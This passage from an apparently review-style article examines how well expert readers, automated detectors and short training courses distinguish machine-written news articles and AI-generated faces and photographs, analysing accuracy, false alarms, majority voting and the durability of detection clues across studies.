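The other three experts stayed mostly accurate. Expert 5 caught 28 of the 30 machine articles in every set, and Expert 4 caught every machine article in both o1-Pro sets. Expert 1 also kept catching most machine articles, but wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles in the last set, compared with three of 120 in the first four sets.

Other readers have found o1 convincing too. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 403 members of the Japanese public. They were more likely to take o1's text for human writing than GPT-4o's, and were more confident in their answers about o1's. But the survey included only one text from each model, so the difference may be specific to those two texts.

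### What a majority vote hides

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 299 of the 300 articles. An article counted as machine-written if at least three experts said it was, so the vote was wrong only when three or more made the same mistake. The experts wrongly flagged human articles 42 times in total, but a majority never flagged the same one.

Voting works well when judges make their mistakes on different articles. If five judges each catch 90% of machine-written articles and their misses are unrelated, a majority vote catches 99%. If one judge stops catching anything, the vote still catches 95%. It catches 73% if two judges fail and nothing if three do, so a panel that looks almost perfect may be only two failures away from catching nothing.

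In the last set, Expert 3 missed all 30 machine-written articles, but the five experts' majority vote caught every one. If Expert 2 had also missed them all, the vote would have caught an article only when the other three all flagged it. At their actual hit rates, that would have happened for about 84% of the articles.

Anyone looking at the individual answers could have noticed the problem without knowing which articles were machine-written. Expert 3 flagged five of the 60 articles in the o1-Pro set and one in the last set. The other four experts each flagged between 28 and 34 in each set.

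The vote's only error was an o1-Pro article about the search for a hidden planet beyond Neptune. Three experts missed it, and according to Russell and colleagues, these three focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure. Judges who look for the same things are more likely to miss the same articles. The paper suggests that experts should learn about one another's clues. This might help each judge, but if the whole panel relies on the same clues, its members could all miss articles from a new generator whose text lacks those clues.

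A teacher or editor usually has to decide alone. Across all five sets, individual experts' hit rates ranged from 59% to 97% and their false-alarm rates from 1% to 12%. The experts' vote produced no false alarms, but it was tested on only 150 human articles, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%.

### What the reliable judges looked at

The five experts favoured different clues. Expert 1 was the only one to notice that the models often gave invented people the same names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Experts 2 and 3 paid attention to grammar and to lists of exactly three items. Expert 4 considered how specific the details were and the writer's apparent motivation, while Expert 5 often asked whether a quotation sounded natural.

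Experts 4 and 5 made the fewest mistakes on the two o1-Pro sets, which fits the idea that their clues last longer than a list of favourite words or names. Some of those clues, such as vague detail and lifeless quotations, also make an article worse whoever wrote it. But two people are too few to establish that their clues last longer, and Expert 1 also did well on the ordinary o1-Pro articles, even though o1-Pro tended to use real people's names instead of inventing them.

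Vocabulary was still the most common clue overall, mentioned in 53% of all explanations, ahead of sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). Knowing which words to look for seems to have been part of the experts' advantage. The non-experts suspected any fancy or unusual word, while the experts knew particular ones, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts also thought that correct grammar pointed to a human writer, and they often wrongly took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine. But vocabulary also misled the experts. They mentioned it in 31% of the explanations for their false alarms, typically because a human journalist had used one of the suspect words.

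When the machine-written text came from o1-Pro, the experts wrote more about signs of human writing. They pointed out, for example, that journalists repeat the word "says", while models use substitutes such as "notes" and "explains". Relying on such signs is risky, as Expert 3's results show, because a model may produce them too.

For the last set, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of clues, combined the lists into a guidebook and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who had the guidebook. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations, down from 57% in the earlier o1-Pro set. They were also less confident, giving the lowest confidence rating to 15% of their answers. But o1-Pro left other signs. For instance, it now named real people relevant to the story, but called them "Dr." or "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

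Software can find comparable signs in fiction. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared 10,272 human stories with versions by five language models. They trained a classifier on narrative choices alone, such as how the plot resolves and how often the story jumps in time. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 93.2%, and it did about as well on stories whose style had been edited. The machine stories tended to over-explain their themes and keep to one tidy plot. A language model extracted these features for the classifier, so it is unclear whether ordinary readers could use them.

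### Does using a chatbot teach the skill?

The 2025 paper's title suggests that people become good detectors by using ChatGPT. The study could not test this, because the researchers selected the experts partly for their detection ability. Counting the original editor, 11 people had the right background, and five of them qualified. None of the four other people in the original group qualified. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. But this comparison may be unfair to the frequent users, because ten of them were first screened on articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Those who failed may still have been much better than the non-experts, whose accuracy on the full set was close to chance.

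The backgrounds of the four non-experts suggest that neither writing experience nor chatbot use is enough on its own to spot machine-made text. Three worked with text (a writer, a copywriter and a transcriber who also edited) but had used language models a few times at most. The fourth used chatbots every day in a finance and operations job.

Larger groups of professionals have also done poorly, so knowing a subject well evidently doesn't teach people how a model writes about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review from 2026, lists a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In other studies it lists, eight spine-surgery faculty and fellows could not tell which personal statements a machine had written, and 45 mental health clinicians could not tell chatbot advice from experts' advice.

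Some evidence suggests that experience with the models helps. In a study by Silva and colleagues, summarised by Zaitsu and colleagues, members of journals' editorial boards struggled to tell machine-written academic papers from human ones, but those who had used language models before did better. On the JudgeGPT website, Loth and colleagues found that people who described themselves as familiar with fake news judged more accurately where an item came from (a correlation of 0.35). This is weaker evidence, because most of the site's items were machine-made, so a generally suspicious person would score well.

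The experts may be skilled because their work gives them labelled examples, though this is an inference that nobody in the 2025 study tested. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that a machine wrote it, and has to read it closely to edit it. People in the Czech feedback trial also saw labelled passages, but only 20 pairs, whereas a working editor may see hundreds of drafts. The finance worker would have known which text was the chatbot's but had less reason to study its style. A copywriter who avoids chatbots studies prose all day but does not know which of it is machine-written.

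This could also explain why frequency of use alone did not predict accuracy in the Czech trial. But causation could run the other way. People with a good ear for prose may be more likely to become editors and to notice patterns in a model's writing once they start using one. A direct test would randomly assign writers to edit either chatbot drafts or human drafts for a few months, then compare how well the two groups detect machine text.

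*Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on education, cites the experts' results and argues that if people can learn to recognise machine-written text, educators and students must make doing so a core skill. The results do not show that a school could teach this skill, because nobody in the study received any teaching and more than half of the people with the relevant experience failed to qualify.

### Other languages and kinds of text

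In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested people with a different kind of experience. They had 19 researchers and practitioners who work with language models judge text in their native languages. The study covered nine languages, 11 models and material ranging from news and student essays to tweets. Average accuracy was 87.6%. Wang, Xing and colleagues appear to have chosen the participants for their experience rather than a test score, so the result helps in judging how much selection matters.

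Most of the judgements in Wang's study were on pairs of texts, one human and one machine. Judges who score 87.6% on pairs would score roughly 79% on single texts, assuming they don't favour either answer. Russell's experts, who had to pass a test, averaged about 91% on single articles across all five sets. The two studies also used different texts and models, so choosing experts by test may explain only part of the gap. Many of Wang's judges had also done research on language models or their detection, and some saw labelled examples before they began.

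Performance varied greatly with the kind of text. Five people who judged answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, each got at least 99% right. A judge of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles got 50.7%, and a judge of 900 tweets in Arabic dialects got 50.1%. On the Gulf Arabic tweets, that person correctly identified 81% of the human ones but only 27% of GPT-4o's, which means they answered "human" most of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result on tweets to their short length, and suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it. Many of the tests had only one judge, so a low score could reflect that person's ability rather than the difficulty of the language or genre.

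Some of the experts' clues resembled those in the English study. Human texts more often contained exact numbers, dates and names of people or places, while machine texts were more generic. The machine texts also lacked regional and cultural detail, which a native speaker may be well placed to notice.

In medicine, *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* reports that readers recognised 112 of 160 chatbot answers and wrongly flagged six of 160 human ones. This is far better than guessing, but they still missed three in ten of the chatbot's answers.

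Text that people and models write together is harder to identify. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters had to distinguish five levels of AI involvement, from purely human writing through light and heavy AI editing to purely machine-written text. They got 19% right, about what random guessing would give. They labelled 17 of the 30 purely machine-written texts as mixtures. The machine articles in Russell's sets were all entirely machine-written, so the experts' near-perfect vote is little evidence of how well they would judge a student essay that a chatbot has polished.

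Good results in everyday settings may also depend on people making little effort to hide their use of AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes two raters who read survey answers independently and suspected the use of a language model in 17.9% of them. They agreed fairly well with each other (0.718 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and mostly agreed with a set of automatic checks. The paper attributes their success largely to respondents not using tactics to evade detection.

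### Experts and machines in 2026

In early 2025, five good human judges voting together could beat nearly every automatic detector. Only Pangram, a commercial product, matched their overall hit rate of 99.3%, and it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human articles. Russell and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the experts' guidebook and asked it to judge the articles. At best, it caught 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. In the last set, it caught one of 30 machine-written articles.

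General-purpose models have since become much better at telling whether a person or a model wrote a text's prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the 2025 study, tested 72 language models with a simple prompt. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On a much larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. No human panel has shown a false-alarm rate that low, and showing it would take thousands of judgements. The models are also cheaper: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost less than three cents a document, while each expert in the 2025 study earned about $2.82 an article.

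People could once explain what looked wrong with a text and detectors couldn't, but that advantage has shrunk as well. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents a detector that comments on the text it judges, and compares its comments with those of Russell's experts on 200 articles. Other language models preferred the detector's comments in 72.3% of the comparisons, possibly in part because they were longer. The comparison also didn't test whether either set of comments would help a reader tell if a text was machine-made.

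Automatic detectors can fail on new generators too. Pangram 4 flagged at most a quarter of the mathematics-heavy passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, according to *SnapJudge* (2026). The paper's own detectors also did worse on these models, but they improved after training on data that included 1,150 of the models' passages, about 1.5% of the total. One text detector went from catching 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs to 65%, and from 43% of Claude Opus 5.5's to 59%. A few labelled examples from a new generator might help a person like Expert 3 in the same way.

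No replication of the 2025 study with newer generators appears to have been published. The evidence that human experts can detect machine-made text almost perfectly therefore still comes from five people tested on the output of 2024 models. Experts who have kept using chatbots may have kept up with the changes, or they may be relying on signs that no longer appear in newer models' output.

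## Short courses in spotting AI-generated faces

The experts who spotted machine-written articles probably owed much of their skill to regular work with chatbots, which few people have time for. Researchers have tried to teach people directly how to spot AI-generated faces, in sessions of five minutes to an hour. Some courses teach people to look for artefacts, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly. Others train them to notice a face's overall impression, such as how symmetrical or memorable it is.

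Most of these experiments used faces from StyleGAN, a series of image generators from Nvidia. StyleGAN2 dates from 2020 and StyleGAN3 from 2021. StyleGAN is a GAN, in which one neural network produces faces and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

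### Why untrained viewers do worse than chance

People often do worse than chance when they judge whether StyleGAN faces are real. Miller, Steward and colleagues tested 124 adults and reanalysed earlier data in *AI Hyperrealism* (2023). People judged White AI faces to be human more often than the faces of real people, an effect the researchers named AI hyperrealism. Those who made the most errors were also the most confident.

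The usual explanation is that the generated faces are unusually average. Psychologists often describe faces as points in a "face-space", with one dimension for each way faces differ. The average face lies in the middle, and distinctive faces lie further out. Most real faces are near the middle on any one dimension, and Gray and colleagues explain that a GAN's learning process makes its faces cluster there even more. The generated faces therefore look typical and familiar, and viewers take familiarity as a sign of a real person.

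The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* reports that people in Miller's experiments relied on how memorable and familiar a face seemed, which did not help them, and neglected symmetry, which would have helped. They correctly treated attractiveness as a sign of AI. Dawel, Mah and colleagues, in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, add that people often suspect slightly odd faces of being AI-generated, although real people are more likely to have unusual features. The Czech readers who took the easier passage for the human one made a similar mistake.

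### Lessons about artefacts

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published an early study of such training in 2022. In their first experiment, 315 people with no training judged 128 faces each and got about 48% right, according to The Decoder's *People don't recognize deepfakes and trust them more*. Another 219 people, who first learned which features can reveal a StyleGAN2 face, got 59% right. The second group also received feedback after every face, so the lesson may not explain the whole improvement. But their accuracy did not rise over the 128 faces, which suggests that the feedback added little.

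A year later, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg compared three kinds of training. One group saw labelled fakes, another got advice about artefacts, and a third got the same advice with reminders. According to Gray and colleagues' summary, accuracy was around 60%, and none of the three was significantly better than no training.

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what such lessons change. They showed 237 people in the United States three sets of 32 faces, with a training session after each of the first two. Half the faces in each set were real, a quarter came from StyleGAN2 and a quarter from StyleGAN3.

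The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first took a tutorial on faulty accessories, odd skin texture and distorted backgrounds. The second got no advice, but pressed a button to see three real faces, then another to see a fake that combined the race and gender of those faces. They did this eight times in each session. The third had both kinds of training.

| All three groups together | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
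|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 52.0% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 36.0% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy | 58.0% | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Criterion, c | 0.15 | −0.16 | −0.18 |

The last two rows, calculated from the average rates, suggest that people gained skill in the first session but also became more suspicious. If only their suspicion had changed, the hit rate would still have risen from 52% to about 64%, so suspicion explains more than half of the improvement on fakes. A second session gave no further benefit, and overall accuracy fell slightly, mostly in the group that had only the tutorial.

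The tutorial-only group's accuracy on real faces fell from 59.1% in the first session to 54.0% in the second, while the other two groups' accuracy fell by about one point. The gap was wider among people who started above the median. With the tutorial alone, their accuracy on real faces fell from 75.8% before training to 62.1% and then 53.7%, while in the other two groups it ended at around 70%. People picked for a high first score usually score lower the next time, but that should have affected all three groups alike.

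Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the training material. The tutorial showed only fakes, so people who took it learned many reasons to call a face synthetic but never saw a labelled real face with a strange earring or a blurred background. The other groups saw labelled examples of both real and synthetic faces. Nightingale and Farid did not report a similar bias, perhaps because their feedback also told people when they had mistaken a real face for a synthetic one.

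People can also discover artefacts for themselves. In the group that had no tutorial, 54% later named at least one of the three artefacts the tutorial covered. Across all groups, about one person in ten found others, such as an extra tooth.

Every fake in the training came from StyleGAN3, so the experiment also tested whether the skill transferred to another generator, StyleGAN2. People were much worse at catching StyleGAN2 faces, which Nightingale and Farid had chosen for their lack of obvious artefacts, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the skill had not carried over well. Their averages allow a more favourable reading, because people improved on both generators. After one session, the hit rate rose from about 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2 faces and from about 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3 faces. Sensitivity, which accounts for the rise in false alarms, improved by 0.4 to 0.5 for both. The StyleGAN2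 score was lower afterwards mainly because it started lower. However, both generators were trained on the same collection of photographs, so the result only shows transfer between closely related generators.

Everyone in Chen's experiment had some form of training, so practice alone might explain part of the gain. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) included a control group. The 184 participants judged 16 faces, then either took a course or had a coffee break, then judged 16 more. The course taught people to inspect a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and showed them typical artefacts.

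After the course, participants correctly identified 79.1% of AI-generated faces, up from 57.0%, but their accuracy on real faces fell from 77.9% to 63.2%. The control group, which took a coffee break instead, barely changed on either measure, so practice did not cause these shifts. Sensitivity, the ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, rose only from about 0.94 to 1.15. The response criterion moved from 0.30 to −0.24, meaning that participants became more inclined to call any face AI-generated. The trained group's final overall accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than the control group's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

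Half of the fakes came from StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model. Before the course, people caught 25% of the StyleGAN2 faces and 89% of the diffusion faces. Afterwards they caught 63% and 95%. They also flagged far more real faces as fake, so the small rise for diffusion faces reflects a greater readiness to call any face fake. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell fakes from real faces, stayed at about 2 for diffusion faces and rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 for StyleGAN2 faces. These results rest on only four images of each type of fake before the course and four after it, and Rehman and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about diffusion models in general.

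### Five minutes of training for ordinary viewers and super-recognisers

Some people are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and police forces have used them to identify suspects. Gray and colleagues tested whether these super-recognisers are also good at spotting AI-generated faces, and whether a short lesson helps them as much as it helps everyone else. The 664 participants included 283 super-recognisers, who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of face memory or face matching.

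The test used 80 real faces from the photo website Flickr and 80 StyleGAN3 faces, none with hats, glasses or hands in the way. In one experiment, people saw a single face for up to ten seconds and answered "real" or "not real". In the other, people saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and picked the synthetic one.

The lesson took about five minutes. People saw six synthetic faces, each with a caption pointing out what was wrong, such as a "middle tooth". They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the six examples again. The test used different images and gave no feedback.

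| | Typical viewers, untrained | Typical viewers, trained | Super-recognisers, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, single faces | 31% | 51% | 41% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Criterion, c | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Time per face | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | 2.2 s | 4.3 s |
| Correct choices, pairs | 42% | 48% | 54% | 64% |

The typical viewers were members of the public whom the researchers paid through Prolific, a recruitment website. A group of untrained, unpaid volunteers with ordinary scores on the face tests did about as badly (d′ = −0.47), so the poor result was not limited to paid participants.

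After the lesson, typical viewers caught more synthetic faces, but more than half of the increase came from a greater readiness to call any face fake. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they could tell synthetic faces from real ones, did not differ reliably from zero. Untrained viewers had a d′ of −0.49, meaning they judged synthetic faces to be real more often than they did real faces. The lesson removed that bias but did not give typical viewers a usable skill.

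Super-recognisers were guessing without training, but after the same five minutes of it they showed modest skill. They caught more of the AI-generated faces, and the averages imply that they wrongly flagged about 37% of real faces with or without training. Their gain in sensitivity looks larger than typical viewers' (0.71 against 0.42), but the difference could be due to chance.

Trained people also did better with pairs of faces, where suspicion can't affect the score, but training helped less than it did with single faces. Typical viewers still scored at chance after training, while trained super-recognisers scored clearly above it.

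Gray and colleagues trained new participants, not the people they had already tested. The two columns for each kind of viewer therefore describe different people, and the study didn't measure how much any individual improved. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the trained and untrained groups, so differences between the groups could have affected the results. Such differences probably didn't inflate the gain among super-recognisers, since the trained ones scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests. The same check isn't possible for the Prolific participants, because the untrained ones took no face tests.

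People improved on most of the synthetic faces, not just a few badly rendered ones. Among typical viewers, the hit rate rose by more than ten points for 47 of the 80 faces and fell for nine. Among super-recognisers, it rose by that much for 55 and fell for three. People also took nearly twice as long over each face after the lesson. Looking longer does not explain the super-recognisers' advantage, though, because the untrained volunteers took about as long and scored far lower.

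A lesson about artefacts helped super-recognisers at least as much as it helped other people. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers rely on something else, because the lesson should have helped them less if they had already been noticing artefacts. An earlier experiment by Dunn and colleagues supports this, since its super-recognisers were less likely than other people to be misled by how familiar or memorable a face seemed. A later version of that work compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 other people, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. According to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Dunn now suspects there may also be "super-AI-face-detectors" and hopes to find out whether others can learn their strategies.

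Gray and colleagues suggest that trained super-recognisers could help with online identity checks, but on these figures they could not do them alone. If 50 of 1,000 profile photographs were synthetic, a trained super-recogniser would catch about 32 of them and wrongly flag around 350 real people.

Gray and colleagues also propose combining several people's answers, which would help somewhat with trained super-recognisers. If five of them made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would catch about 75% of the fakes and wrongly flag about 27% of the real faces. Voting would make untrained typical viewers less accurate. Each catches 31% of the fakes, but a majority of five would catch about 18%, because most of them mistake the fakes for real faces.

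### Lessons about overall impressions

If viewers misread the overall impression of a face, a course could teach them to read it correctly. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, tried this with 45 people at the Australian National University. Each person rated about 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told participants which faces were AI-generated but left them to work out how the two kinds differed on those qualities.

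Before and after the training, participants took tests with faces that had not appeared in it. In one test, they saw two human faces and one generated by StyleGAN3 and had to pick the AI face, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Everyone improved, and several people came close to 100%. They also became faster, and their confidence matched their accuracy only after the training.

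A score of 40% on this test corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, and 80% to about 1.6. This gain of 1.4 is about twice the largest from the artefact courses, where gains ranged from about 0.2 in Rehman's experiment to 0.7 for Gray's super-recognisers. Greater suspicion can't explain it, because each set of three faces contained exactly one synthetic face. Dawel and colleagues also ruled out practice on the test with a control study in which people took it twice without training.

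A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training with new participants, and the researchers describe the results as equally strong. MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* gives the gain there as "nearly 30 per cent" after less than an hour of training, but does not say whether this means percentage points. The training also worked online, so it would be cheap to offer widely.

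It is less certain that the six qualities caused the improvement. Dawel's participants studied about 100 labelled faces for up to about an hour, while Gray's had five minutes, six annotated fakes and ten practice faces. More time and more labelled examples might have produced much of the difference. More than half of Chen's second group noticed artefacts without any advice, and Dawel's participants could have done the same while rating symmetry. The test-retest control group can't separate these explanations because it had no training. Separating them would require a group that studied the same labelled faces for the same time but rated them on something irrelevant.

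Labels alone might not have been enough. Nightingale and Farid's participants were told the right answer for each of 128 faces in a row and did not improve as they went. Chen's participants gained nothing from a second session. Those experiments differed from Dawel's in other ways too, but they make it plausible that people need some guidance on where to look before they can learn much from labels.

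A British course, DISCERN-AI, gives more explicit directions. Mansi Pattni and Tina Seabrooke led its development at the University of Southampton, whose *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes its three parts. The first teaches that proportionate, familiar faces are more likely to be AI-generated and memorable ones are more likely to be real, which is the opposite of what people assume. The second covers signs that people overlook, such as a highly polished image, which suggests AI, or a quirky face, which suggests a real person. The third teaches people to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help. The course takes 15 to 20 minutes.

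The course plan, described in a University of Southampton project outline, combined this advice with practice. Trainees would see a mix of real and AI faces, guess which was which and then learn the answer, with each block focusing on one feature. Dawel's trainees had to work out for themselves whether each clue suggested a real or an AI face, whereas DISCERN-AI trainees are told.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, the preprint on the course, reports four experiments with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results later. The first experiment tested people before and after the course, and the second compared the course with a control task. In the other two, people did a shortened course or a control task, then took one test immediately and another 20 days later.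 The preprint reports that in every experiment people did worse than chance before the course or after the control task, and better than chance after the course, even at 20 days.

The 20-day result is evidence that people do not quickly forget what they learned. Participants did not expect the follow-up, so they had no reason to revise for it. But the faces still came from StyleGAN2, so the result does not show whether the skill works on faces from newer models. Dawel's group has not yet established whether its own training lasts.

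DISCERN-AI raised the hit rate and also lowered the false-alarm rate, which none of the artefact courses clearly did. One likely reason is that a misread impression causes both kinds of error. Someone who thinks memorable faces are fake will judge memorable real faces to be synthetic and forgettable synthetic faces to be real, so correcting that belief reduces both errors. A lesson about artefacts mainly gives people reasons to call a face fake. It offers little help in recognising real faces, because a face without a visible fault may still be synthetic.

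Practice with labelled real faces may also matter. Chen's tutorial had none, and false alarms rose. Gray's lesson included real faces in its feedback, and the super-recognisers' false alarms stayed level. An artefact course with as many labelled real faces as DISCERN-AI might avoid some of the bias, but no experiment has compared the two approaches with the same examples and amount of time.

Trained people also fail to use much of the available evidence. The Southampton team's computer models learned from the same cues as the trainees and reached 94% accuracy, so overall impressions contain enough information to identify nearly all the fakes, at least among StyleGAN2 faces.

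### Whether impressions will outlast artefacts

Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that a generator builds a new face from patterns shared by millions of photographs, rather than copying particular people, so its faces tend to look typical. The next version of a generator can fix an artefact such as a misshapen ear, but the averageness comes from the method itself. For this reason, Dawel and colleagues suggest that training people to use their overall impression of a face "may offer a more durable defense" than training them to look for artefacts.

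Good evidence supports the first half of this argument, that lessons about artefacts will lose their value. Experiments on passport fraud offer a close parallel. A fraudster can blend two people's faces into one photograph so that both can use one passport. Gray and colleagues describe one experiment in which training helped people spot these blends when the images still had blurred hair and jawlines. In another, the researchers had removed those faults and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, and the training had no effect. Criminals can also avoid visible faults in generated faces, even if the generator never improves. They can produce dozens of portraits and use one without such faults, as Dawel points out in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026).

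The evidence that averageness will remain a useful cue is much weaker. Super-recognisers seem to rely more on impressions than on artefacts, and in Dunn's earlier experiment they did better than chance at spotting StyleGAN2 faces. Gray's untrained super-recognisers performed at chance with StyleGAN3. The two experiments used different images and people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that impressions can also become less useful from one version to the next.

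Newer kinds of generator give conflicting results. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people correctly identified only 20% of faces made in ChatGPT as synthetic and wrongly flagged 38% of the real ones. Viewers can therefore find synthetic faces more convincing than real ones even when StyleGAN did not make them. This fits a lasting bias towards the average, but it doesn't show that averageness was the cause.

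Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found by contrast that faces made by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, seemed less real than photographs. After only a few labelled examples, 172 adults aged 18 to 30 judged 20 real and 20 Firefly faces, each shown for 2.75 seconds. They got 65.5% right, with a d′ of 0.85. They called 74% of the real faces real, but only 43% of the Firefly faces.

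Participants also rated how much each face would stand out in a crowd. The Firefly faces averaged 3.18 out of 5 and the real ones 3.05, so someone who has learned to treat distinctive faces as real would judge these images slightly less accurately.

Smooth skin is another example. DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore it, which is sound advice for StyleGAN2 faces. In Ivory's experiment, people who said they had paid more attention to skin smoothness were more accurate. None of the other seven qualities, which included symmetry, proportion, familiarity and memorability, was significantly linked to accuracy. These were people's own reports, so they may not reflect what guided their answers. Even so, someone who took the Southampton course could be ignoring the most useful sign in a Firefly portrait.

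Users can also change the impression that a face makes. StyleGAN2 did not let researchers specify what a face should look like, and the ChatGPT experiment used a different generator partly because it allowed this. A generator may tend towards average faces by default, but someone who knows that investigators look for bland, symmetrical faces could ask for a crooked nose and an awkward expression.

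Dawel says that StyleGAN faces are among the most convincing fakes available, and that the next step is to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces. A direct test would teach one group to look for artefacts and another to use their impressions of the faces, with the same StyleGAN faces and the same amount of practice, and then test both groups on faces from several newer generators. Guo and colleagues' course, which covers five generators, is closer to that test than any of the experiments here.

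Dawel and colleagues think their method could adapt to new models through new training images, but they have no evidence yet that this would work. If it does, the teaching method may remain useful after the clues it now teaches stop working. People would still need new labelled faces whenever a generator changed, and someone would have to notice that the old training no longer worked.

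## Intelligence analysts judging photographs of people and scenes

The face courses used cropped portraits, mostly from one family of generators. News and intelligence pictures usually show more than a face, such as hands, furniture, shop signs or a crowd. In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested a half-hour course on this wider range of pictures with 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts came from several agencies and wrote daily briefs for the president and other senior officials, according to *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (Kwok, 2026).

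The test used 47 real photographs and 50 images generated by the diffusion models Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. Each photograph had a generated counterpart with a similar subject, pose and setting, but the analysts saw one image at a time. Each image was a portrait, a full-body shot of one person, a posed group shot or a candid group shot.

All 97 images came from a larger collection that Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) had shown to 50,444 people online for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. The researchers had generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. The online participants correctly identified about 76% of the generated images and 72% of the real ones. The analysts began at about the same level, so their profession gave them no apparent advantage.

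Starting accuracy depends heavily on the choice of images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 difficult images, with fakes from Midjourney, and people got only 54% right. They also spent about seven seconds on each image, compared with 27 for the analysts.

### Swapping the images between groups

A test after a course needs new images, but these may be easier to judge than the ones used before it. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly split a collection of images into two sets of 15. People with no training caught 7 percentage points more of the fakes in one set than in the other, and recognised 12 points more of the real photographs. If everyone had taken the harder set first, they would have appeared to improve without learning anything.

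Kamali and colleagues avoided this problem with a crossover design. They divided their images into two sets, A and B, and randomly assigned the analysts to two groups. One group judged set A before the course and set B after it, and the other did the reverse. The effect of the course on set A is the second group's score after training minus the first group's score before training. For set B, the groups are reversed. If one group is better at the task, that raises the trained score on one set and the untrained score on the other, so averaging the two comparisons cancels the advantage.

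Each analyst judged about 40 images before the course and 40 after it, which gave 2,544 judgements in all.

### What the analysts gained

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 points from 72% (95% interval for the gain, 2.7 to 15.4). The gain was 14.2 points for real photographs (0.7 to 27.7) and a non-significant 4 points for generated images. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36. The criterion moved by −0.12, a slight lean towards answering "AI" that could easily be chance. On these figures, the course mainly taught people to recognise genuine photographs, whereas several courses on faces had made people more suspicious of them.

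However, the percentage gains do not measure the effect of the course, because each is the difference between the improvements of two groups that both took it. On real photographs, for example, one group gained about ten points and the other lost about four, which gives the published 14. The most likely cause of the difference is that set A was easier, since one group moved to it after the course and the other moved away from it.

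The effect of the course is the average of the two groups' changes. Readers can calculate it to within about a point from the published regression.

| Share of correct answers | All images | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, untrained | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| Set A, trained | 78% | 71% | 87% |
| Set B, untrained | 68% | 61% | 77% |
| Set B, trained | 73% | 63% | 84% |
| Average gain, in points | 5.5 | 3 | 8 |
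| Approximate 95% interval | 2 to 9 | −4 to 10 | 3 to 13 |

The analysts clearly got better at catching generated images, but it is unclear whether they got better at recognising real ones. This is the reverse of the published pattern.

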